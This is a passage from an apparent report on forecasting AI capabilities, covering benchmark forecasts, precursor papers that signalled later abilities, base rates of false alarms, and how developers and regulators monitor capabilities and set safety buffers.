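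Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which were higher than most members expected. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who answered more than six months before Todd, had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long AI models' 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)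 reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The increase was about 85% of what the median expert expected by the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

### Cotra's forecast, January 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and had come third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, used the 50% time horizon, which requires a model to succeed only half the time. On 14 January 2026, the best figure was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied a little under 20 hours by December. Recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

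Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate was still below 24 hours and very uncertain. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's judgement therefore rested partly on how few hard tasks remained unsolved, and on reports of AI agents completing well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

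In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra returned to her other predictions for the year with five months left. She had doubted that AI would get a paper into a leading mathematics journal. The summer's results made her think this prediction had failed too, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 to 18 months in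 reality.

The individual predictions had mixed results. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The time horizon was at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' underlying model but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own work, and the overall result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the same period.

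Well-known public predictions have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September 2026. Only the one about Olympiad gold was right. The others included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

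*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a different objection, that benchmark progress exaggerates progress in real work. In November 2026, Naam, a technology writer, compared METR's time horizons, extended to newer models through an index of many benchmarks, with OpenAI and Google data on research tasks their staff gave to AI. For September, the extended horizon was 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap had widened since June.

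Naam's explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. The evidence covers only two companies because Anthropic had not published comparable data. Critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead, that the index might be a poor basis for the comparison, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible. Even if Naam is right, the benchmark forecasts were too low. But treating a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of a researcher's ordinary work would overestimate what a model can do.

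### Why trends helped

The most accurate forecasts of AI progress here were for benchmarks with recent scores and a deadline within about a year, such as RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Forecasters missed on Cybench probably partly because they ignored the trend. The trend in AI's own forecasting ability also held. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolated scores on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled humans (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

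The worst misses came on questions with few or no earlier scores. In mid-2021, forecasters had only a few weak results on MATH. Olympiad gold and a Millennium Prize problem are all-or-nothing events, so there was no trend to extend, and the obvious substitute was the history of human attempts. Many LEAP members who gave low probabilities pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, but that record was weak evidence of how soon AI would be able to solve one.

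Forecasts based on a trend could still be wrong. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new rates, but the faster rate continued. Cotra made a similar compromise. The revenue forecasts were wrong because growth sped up.

Forecasters also had to extend the trend on the right scale. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year. Four years later, it would be 12% if it kept gaining two points a year, or 64% if it kept doubling. Neither rule can continue past 100%, so the S-shaped curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores suit such forecasts better than straight lines.

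### A forecast built on published papers

The clearest recorded use of precursor papers is Steinhardt's own forecast of July 2022. After the first contest results came in, he spent an hour with his research group predicting the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, sets out the reasoning. They went through the Minerva paper to see why the model had done well, then looked for improvements that its developers had not yet made:

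- Minerva chose its final answer by majority vote, but a correct solution often appeared among its attempts even when it lost the vote. A better way of choosing could easily add 8 points.
- More training on mathematics might add about 5 points.
- According to the Chinchilla paper, the developers of PaLM, the model underneath Minerva, had trained it on too little data for its size. Fixing this might add 4 points.
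- Better chain-of-thought prompting could add 3 to 5 points.

They also extended the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Scores would reach 85% a year later at that rate, or 71% if progress slowed to 60% of it. Steinhardt then adjusted slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's estimate, which gave a median of 73%.

For MMLU, he combined two published results. The record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, but Minerva had scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a model with both strengths would reach

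67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

He added further expected gains and settled on a median of 82%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, below what the two existing models together already implied.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) placed the MATH score of 69.6% at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Hypermind's MATH forecast was good, but its MMLU forecast was again far off. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed occurred, though he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

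This is good evidence that reading the papers helped, but it covers only two questions, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Minerva had already made the big jump, so the forecast was about what would follow it. Missing such a paper could lead to a bad forecast. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, held around when Minerva appeared, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and thinks the specialists may have done better simply because they knew about it.

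Some LEAP members also used published signals to forecast progress on the Millennium problems. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the Olympiad gold medals, progress on FrontierMath, and Demis Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities generally ignored or dismissed such statements. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was right about which problem would be solved and about two months too early on the timing, but OpenAI solved it first.

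## Which signals were missed, and how many led nowhere

Steinhardt forecast well in 2022 partly because he knew to read the Minerva paper. Someone looking for the next capability jump doesn't know which paper to read, and has to pick a few signals out of thousands.

### The cases side by side

For each ability, the table gives the closest precursor that outsiders could have read beforehand.

| Ability | Closest precursor | Publisher and place | Wide recognition | Lead time | Kind of surprise |
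|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt | GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI, company report | May 2020 | 15 months | Larger model |
| Writing programs | GPT-3 demonstrations, July 2020 | Early users, online posts | July 2021 | 12 months | New training, on code |
| Reasoning in written steps | Arithmetic in AI Dungeon, July 2020 | Players, 4chan and Twitter | January 2022 | 18 months | Found in an existing model |
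| Using tools | WebGPT, December 2021 | OpenAI, research paper | March 2023 | 15 months | Mostly found in existing models |
| Long reasoning before an answer | STaR, March 2022 | Zelikman and colleagues, research paper | September 2024 | 30 months | New training method |
| Finding software flaws | Big Sleep, November 2024 | Google, company announcement | 2026 | Over a year | Unclear |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | Erdős problem 728, January 2026 | Barreto and Price, online | May 2026 | 4 months | Better models, and partly found in existing ones |

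Most of the lead times are 12 to 18 months, but they depend heavily on the choice of precursor. In-context learning would have a lead time of 19 years if counted from the meta-learning network of 2001, and programming would have only two months if counted from the APPS benchmark. The 19 months for written reasoning in Andy Matuschak's notes is counted from GPT-3's publication, so it measures how long the ability went unused rather than how long anyone had known about it.

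### Five explanations for the neglect

**Some signals may have been missed because the models scored well below trained specialists.** GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, where people scored 89, and STaR solved 10.7% of a set of school problems when the best system solved 55%. In First Proof's own trials, models proved two of ten theorems, all of which the organisers had proved. Comparing GPT-2 with the other systems was misleading, because they had been trained on the task and it had not. The explanation fails for WebGPT, whose answers evaluators preferred to those of its human demonstrators.

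Some signals were missed because they were published outside academic venues. The clearest example is what AI Dungeon players found, and the GPT-3 programming demonstrations are a weaker one. But GPT-2 was noticed even though it was a company report, and Karpathy's blog post about imitation Linux code went viral. The meta-learning work of 2001 was published through academic channels, yet only a small group of specialists drew on it. Informally published signals seem easiest to miss when the posts also lack scores that others could try to beat.

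Restricted access to GPT-3 held back work on both written reasoning and programming, because few researchers could use the model before November 2021. This explanation doesn't fit STaR, which started from an open model, so anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the work. It also doesn't fit problem 728, which Barreto and Price solved with a model that the public could use.

Programming is the best example of a signal missed for **lack of a repeatable test**. Until 2021 most researchers measured how closely a model's code resembled human code, and few ran the code. The players' screenshots weren't a repeatable test either. This explanation doesn't fit reasoning models, for which good tests had existed since 2021.

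**Some signals may have been missed because researchers expected progress to come from elsewhere.** In programming, they expected it to come from search. In the case of in-context learning, they favored fine-tuning or believed that language requires contact with the world. For reasoning models, they favored tree search and grading individual steps. Many mathematicians thought that skill at exam questions would not carry over to research. This explanation covers the most cases, but it is the hardest to test, because every active field has rival theories and one could be found for almost any success.

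None of the five fits tool use well, because OpenAI had published a measured result with a famous model and specialists knew about it. The public noticed a product in 2023. Software security is similar, since DARPA's contest was public and its organisers counted the flaws each system found.

### Promising signals that led nowhere

The discussion so far starts from known successes, and someone who searches backwards from a success will nearly always find a precursor. This is a serious objection because some signals that looked at least as good at the time were false alarms.

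In October 2014, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory it could read and write. It learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it could copy much longer ones, while an LSTM soon made errors beyond that length. Santoro and colleagues later used a similar memory in experiments on handwritten characters. The language models that went on to do arithmetic and write programs had no such memory, although a reader of the early results could reasonably have concluded that adding one would lead networks to learn general algorithms.

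Whether the Neural Turing Machine was a false alarm depends on what people expected it to lead to. It could find an item in memory by comparing the memory's contents with a query, and transformers do something similar with the preceding text. A generous judge could therefore count it as a precursor of the transformer, though not of the external memory it was named for.

Capsule networks are a plainer case. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published them in 2017 as an alternative to the usual networks for recognising images. A capsule is a group of units whose joint output gives the probability that an object or part is present, along with details such as its position and angle. The network then counts a nose and a mouth as a face only if they are placed as they would be in a face. It misread 0.25% of handwritten digits and separated overlapping digits better than a conventional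 network. On small colour photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, much higher than that of the best conventional systems. Supporters hoped that capsules would need fewer examples and cope better with new viewpoints, but image recognition continued to improve through larger conventional networks and then transformers.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest opened in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and eleven tasks won awards. These signals had much of what a forecaster wants, with measured scores, several model sizes and a clear trend. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested larger models, up to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Scores still declined steadily on only four of the eleven tasks, while on six they fell and then rose as model size increased. GPT-4 later did well on Hindsight Neglect, one of the eleven.

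One possible rule for separating these failures from the successes is to trust a signal only if a language model already shows the behaviour weakly and its scores rise with model size. GPT-2 meets this test, while capsules and the Neural Turing Machine do not. But the rule also excludes the AI Dungeon players, who had no scores, and STaR, which used one main model, and it was made up after the outcomes were known. Tree search and step-by-step marking belong to both the failures and the rival theories. They drew attention away from simpler methods partly because they had promising results of their own.

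### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even a skilled reader will raise mostly false alarms if true precursors are rare. Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 papers, flags 80% of the true precursors, and wrongly flags 10% of the other papers. The base rate is the share of papers that are true precursors.

| True precursors among 1,000 papers | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
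|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | under 1% |

The general formula is

share right = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, h is the share of true precursors that the reader flags, and f is the share of other papers flagged by mistake. The reader is equally skilled in every row. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the reader could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of the other papers.

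It is easy to underestimate f. For example, Howe's alarm for a forming circuit gave no false alarms until Howe designed a language to trigger one.

Publication is also a poor filter for these signals, because nearly all published papers report success. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the new method reportedly beat the traditional ones, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. The same paper cites evidence from psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome.

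### Has anyone counted?

Nobody appears to have drawn a sample of AI papers without regard to their later fame and counted how many pointed to an ability that then arrived. The nearest thing is a count of research topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers from five leading conferences and looked for topics about to surge. A topic raised the alarm in 2022 if it met four conditions:

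- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

A topic counted as surging if, in some year from 2023 to 2025, it had at least three times as many papers as in 2022. Of 223 topics, 30 surged, a base rate of 13.5%. The alarm went off for 71 topics, of which 19 surged. The other 52 were false alarms, including federated learning and contrastive learning. The alarm missed the other 11 topics that surged, including interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

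So 27% of the alarms were correct, twice the rate for random picks. If only 1% of topics surged and the hit and error rates stayed the same, about 2% of alarms would be correct, by the formula above.

In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) rated such forecasts with a single score from weather forecasting, the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, false alarms and misses. The score for the AI topics was 19/82, or 23%, slightly below the 25% that an American intelligence research programme had used as its threshold.

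Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they based the conditions partly on topics they already knew had surged later, such as large language models. The total number of papers also rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that only kept its share would have more than doubled, which is much of the growth needed to triple.

The bigger problem is that paper counts rise after abilities appear. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword until 2022, two years after GPT-3. Papers labelled "reasoning" went from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, so the alarm for that topic went off after o1 was public.

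*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure. Before anyone can know the result, the forecaster fixes the date, the full list of candidates, a short list of picks, the rule for success, and the comparison with chance. A cryptographic fingerprint with a public timestamp prevents later changes to the list.

A detector's measured advantage over chance depends heavily on how chance is defined. Gracia tested a detector on past medical literature, with 120 places to fill. A pick succeeded if the topic's yearly papers tripled within three years and reached at least 100. The detector filled 85 places with successes. Random picks from all topics would have filled about 2, which makes the detector almost fifty times as good as chance. Random picks from the detector's own candidates would have filled about 27, and against this fairer comparison it was about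 three times as good. Gracia also found that choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the scores added six successes to an earlier version.

These results are retrospective, and Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists. The sealed forecasts come due in 2029 and 2030. Gracia surveyed earlier work and found no company or public programme that had scored its own past lists, and only one academic study, Khanbayov and Kurban's, that froze its criteria before testing them on later data.

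A similar count for AI abilities could go as follows:

1. Draw papers at random from a single year, along with blog and forum posts, and ignore how famous any of them became.
2. Have readers write down which ability, if any, each item points to. People remember what happened next, so either the items must be new or the reader must be a language model trained only on older text.
3. Fix what would count as the ability arriving, such as a given benchmark score within three years.
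4. After the deadline, count hits and false alarms, and compare them with random picks from the same sample.
5. Separately, list the abilities that surprised people during those years, and check how many had a precursor anywhere in the sample.

The sample would have to be large. If one item in a hundred is a true precursor, a sample of 500 would contain about five, too few to measure a hit rate.

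### Late recognition in science

Researchers who study citations call a paper that is ignored for years and then suddenly becomes popular a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure of this, the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year:

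B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed over t from 0 to the peak year

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, and ℓ_t is the height of the line that year. Suppose an invented paper gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so B = 5 + 10 + 15 = 30. If citations had grown along the line, B would be zero. Dividing by c_t lowers B for papers that were cited early. A paper's awakening is the year when its citation curve lies farthest from the line.

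Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption, the sticking of dissolved substances to surfaces, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Citations to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen began to rise sharply in 1994. No gap in the scores separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

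That last result resembles the path of ideas from board games to reasoning models, but most of the precursors in the table were not long-neglected papers. Researchers cited GPT-2 from the start, and the players' posts were outside the citation record. A better candidate is a 1992 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one network keeps changing the weights of another as the input arrives, so that the changing weights serve as short-term memory. Irie and Gershman describe a direct mathematical connection between this design and the transformer. They cite a 2021 paper for the link, which came too late to warn anyone because transformers had already succeeded.

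Searching through ignored papers for the next precursor would be slow. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which used looser criteria, estimated the chance at about one in a thousand.

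An author's reputation is known before a new paper has citations. In *KnowMe Paper Radar*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reputation as a predictor of early citations on 10,386 new papers. Those with an established author were twice as likely to reach the top tenth. Filtering by reputation would have favoured the Neural Turing Machine and capsule networks, but not the work of a pseudonymous Twitter user who got a game to do arithmetic.

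### Forecasting topics from networks of concepts

In a 2023 paper, Mario Krenn and colleagues tried to forecast AI research using a network of about 64,000 concepts. Two concepts are linked if they have appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. The task was to predict from a past year's network which unlinked pairs researchers would later connect. The best of ten methods relied on hand-chosen features of the network, such as how many neighbours two concepts share, rather than on a neural network that learned everything itself.

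Even a correct forecast of this kind only predicts that people will study two things together, not that the combination will work. The link between "language model" and "calculator" might have been easy to predict in 2019, but nobody could have inferred from it how well Toolformer would perform.

The baseline also matters in a 2019 study by Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues, which Gracia describes. They trained a model on 3.3 million abstracts to suggest materials that turn heat into electricity. Within five years, researchers were eight times as likely to study a material from its top 50 suggestions as a random material, but only three times as likely as a random material with a suitable basic electronic property.

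### Can language models tell which ideas will work?

A more direct approach is to have a language model predict an experiment's result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods from the same paper and asked which did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models did no better than chance.

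Experts also found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. Each researcher spent about nine minutes per pair. Picking the best researcher for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

The system might do well just by picking the newer idea, since researchers seldom publish a new method unless it beats the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects, where this bias should be weaker, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

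Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got almost the same accuracy, 77.1%, from a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Their main test set covers the same years as the training set, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test models on a different skill, judging which research is worth doing. They collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference, and estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and with so few pairs, most models' scores were hard to distinguish from chance. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the human judges had only about ten minutes per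 proposal and that the models did very little work on each. The preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals.

Models do much better when they can learn from results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design a series of experiments on eight machine learning problems while a separate program did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the estimate of its efficiency ranges from 1.15 to 4.4 times the expert's. The problems were chosen to give quick, clear feedback, which a reader of a new paper doesn't get.

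In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested how well language models judge experiments before the results are known. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, forecast the outcomes and ranked the proposals. Separate copies of two of those models then attempted every experiment and produced results for 412. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. The models' top-ranked proposals were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the proposals the models had written down first. Kanke also cites work showing that language models are strongly biased towards approving research proposals, which would lead to many false alarms.

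*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to forecasting a field. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from 2026. Together, the models covered the tasks and methods that people later used, but they rarely proposed the concrete approaches.

None of these tests measures the skill needed to spot a precursor. They score an idea by how well it works now or by whether people adopt it, but the importance of several precursors depended on models that did not yet exist. For example, someone who perfectly predicted how written reasoning steps affect small models would have advised against using them. In 2022, the correct label for STaR would have been "a modest improvement on school arithmetic". To recognize its importance, a reader would have had to predict how the same training would work on a much stronger model.

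## What the record implies for capability monitoring

Capability monitoring means regularly measuring and forecasting what AI systems can do, so that safeguards are ready in time. Monitors cannot rely on spotting the paper that precedes a jump, because even a skilled reader would raise mostly false alarms. They can still test models and allow for what the tests miss. The most helpful practice depends on whether an ability comes from a larger model, a discovery about an existing one, or a new way of training.

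### What monitoring consists of in late 2026

Developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. The leading companies also have safety frameworks, which are written policies that set ability thresholds and specify the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

Outside evaluators check some of this work. METR, which measures the time horizons described earlier, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR has also run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models too. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the institute's October 2026 guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models. A month earlier, *Anthropic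 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing in Britain.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets out duties for developers who sign it. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Under the EU's AI Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to have systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

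Signatories have to evaluate a model throughout its life, not just before release. They also have to write a safety framework, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says includes forecasting methods and the events that trigger an evaluation. In its main forecast, a signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory has to explain its assumptions. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. Since surveys have usually predicted slower progress than occurred, a signatory that relied on them would tend to prepare too late.

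### Abilities that people find after release

A pre-release test measures only what the testers manage to elicit. Players of AI Dungeon got GPT-3 to do arithmetic it had failed in OpenAI's tests, so a low score is better read as a lower limit on what a model can do.

Tom Davidson and three colleagues estimated how far above that limit later discoveries might take a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* expresses gains from prompting, tools and further training in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

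gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation that would have produced the same score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the computation.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning steps. With it, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model outscored the 540-billion-parameter version without it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so their training computation was proportional to their size. The prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score by at least as much as multiplying its training computation by 540/62, or about 9.

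The table gives estimates for some of the techniques described earlier. The third column gives the cost of the extra training as a share of the original training.

| Technique | Gain | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, on facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, on answering questions | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, on several tests | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
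| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions, on GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| A verifier trained on judgements of each step, compared with an ordinary verifier | about 8 | 0.001% | unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible programs, on HumanEval | over 10 | none | about 80 times |

Many people can afford to attempt the extra training, and a rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation can miss it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the AI Act's threshold.

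Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that models that answer directly become dangerous once trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If someone later finds a technique with a gain of 9, a model trained with 10^25 operations will be just as dangerous, so the developer needs safeguards from 10^25 operations onwards. If its training computation grows fourfold a year, it needs them about 19 months sooner than the tests alone would suggest.

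A developer can also express the same margin as a test score. If a score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in computation, a ninefold increase raises it by 20 × log₁₀(9), or about 19 points. If a score of 60% would be dangerous, the developer should act at 41%. A developer can also make each task easier to pass. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

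These margins are rough. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made written steps look more valuable than they were, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in newer models. Developers can also combine techniques. Multiplying the gains from written steps and a verifier would give a combined gain of more than 230, but Davidson and colleagues suspect the actual figure is much lower, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

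A harder problem arises when more training computation barely improves the score. LaMDA's answer-only scores on MultiArith, for example, hardly rose with size, yet writing out the steps greatly improved the largest model's score. That improvement cannot be expressed as a ratio of training computation, because on that trend no realistic increase in training would have matched it. Davidson and colleagues warn about such cases. A margin based on computing power would have given little protection against the discovery that written steps help, even though it is the best-known discovery of its kind.

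Developers therefore also need to test with the best available techniques and retest when better ones appear. Signatories of the EU code choose what triggers an extra evaluation, so a company could make the publication of a new prompting method one of its triggers. Reports of how people use a released model can also help. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed with signatories how such information could supplement tests before release, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

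When people use a model through a company's servers, the company can look for dangerous uses and block them. Davidson and colleagues think this could reduce the need for a large margin. A developer that lets people download the weights loses that option, so it needs a larger margin from the start.

### Abilities that come with scale

Forecasts made before training work best for abilities that come with scale. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4 were mostly accurate, and Snell's fine-tuning method can help forecast abilities on which every existing model scores at chance. During training, developers can test saved snapshots against these forecasts. Alarms based on a model's internal circuits could supplement these tests once researchers know which circuits to watch.

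OpenAI published those forecasts only when it released GPT-4. A company could instead give a forecast to a regulator before training begins and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as Gracia does with forecasts of research topics. When the model came out, the company would reveal the forecast, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. The regulator would get early notice, and the public would eventually learn how reliable the company's forecasts are.

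Capability forecasts are most useful when they predict scores on named tests. The EU code asks for a date when a model will reach a risk tier, which depends on the developer's research plans and budget as well as on how ability grows with computation. If the date is wrong, outsiders can't easily tell which part of the estimate was wrong.

### New training methods

A model's scores are little help in predicting what a new training method will do, so monitors have to look for the method itself. The EU code lists ways for signatories to gather information beyond their own models, including literature reviews, web searches, and forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. It lets signatories decide how thoroughly to search.

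Some public bodies and research groups do related work. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published evidence on AI's abilities and risks, and appeared in full in 2025 and 2026. METR plans to develop better predictors of abilities that could lead to a loss of control over AI. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that shows several leading AI models' estimates of the probability of catastrophes, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). None of these projects is mainly a search for weak early results in papers and forum posts.

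Monitors could try promising methods on the strongest models they can get. Reading alone would probably not be enough, because a precursor's importance often depends on models stronger than the one it used. Testing would have worked well for written reasoning steps, since anyone with access to GPT-3 could have easily tried the players' trick in July 2020.

Monitoring would have given much less notice of reasoning models. Early attempts at reinforcement learning on small models did poorly, and the small mathematics model on which it later worked came out only a month before o1. A group limited to small open models might have learned of the jump only weeks in advance. Developers with larger models could have found out sooner, but they had commercial reasons to keep the result secret.

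### Precursors that stay inside companies

GPT-2 and *WebGPT* were useful warnings because OpenAI chose to publish them with scores. Companies now disclose less. When OpenAI announced o1, it revealed little about how it trained the model, and the first AI systems to settle some famous mathematical problems were internal, so outsiders could not test them.

The clearest evidence of what outsiders miss comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

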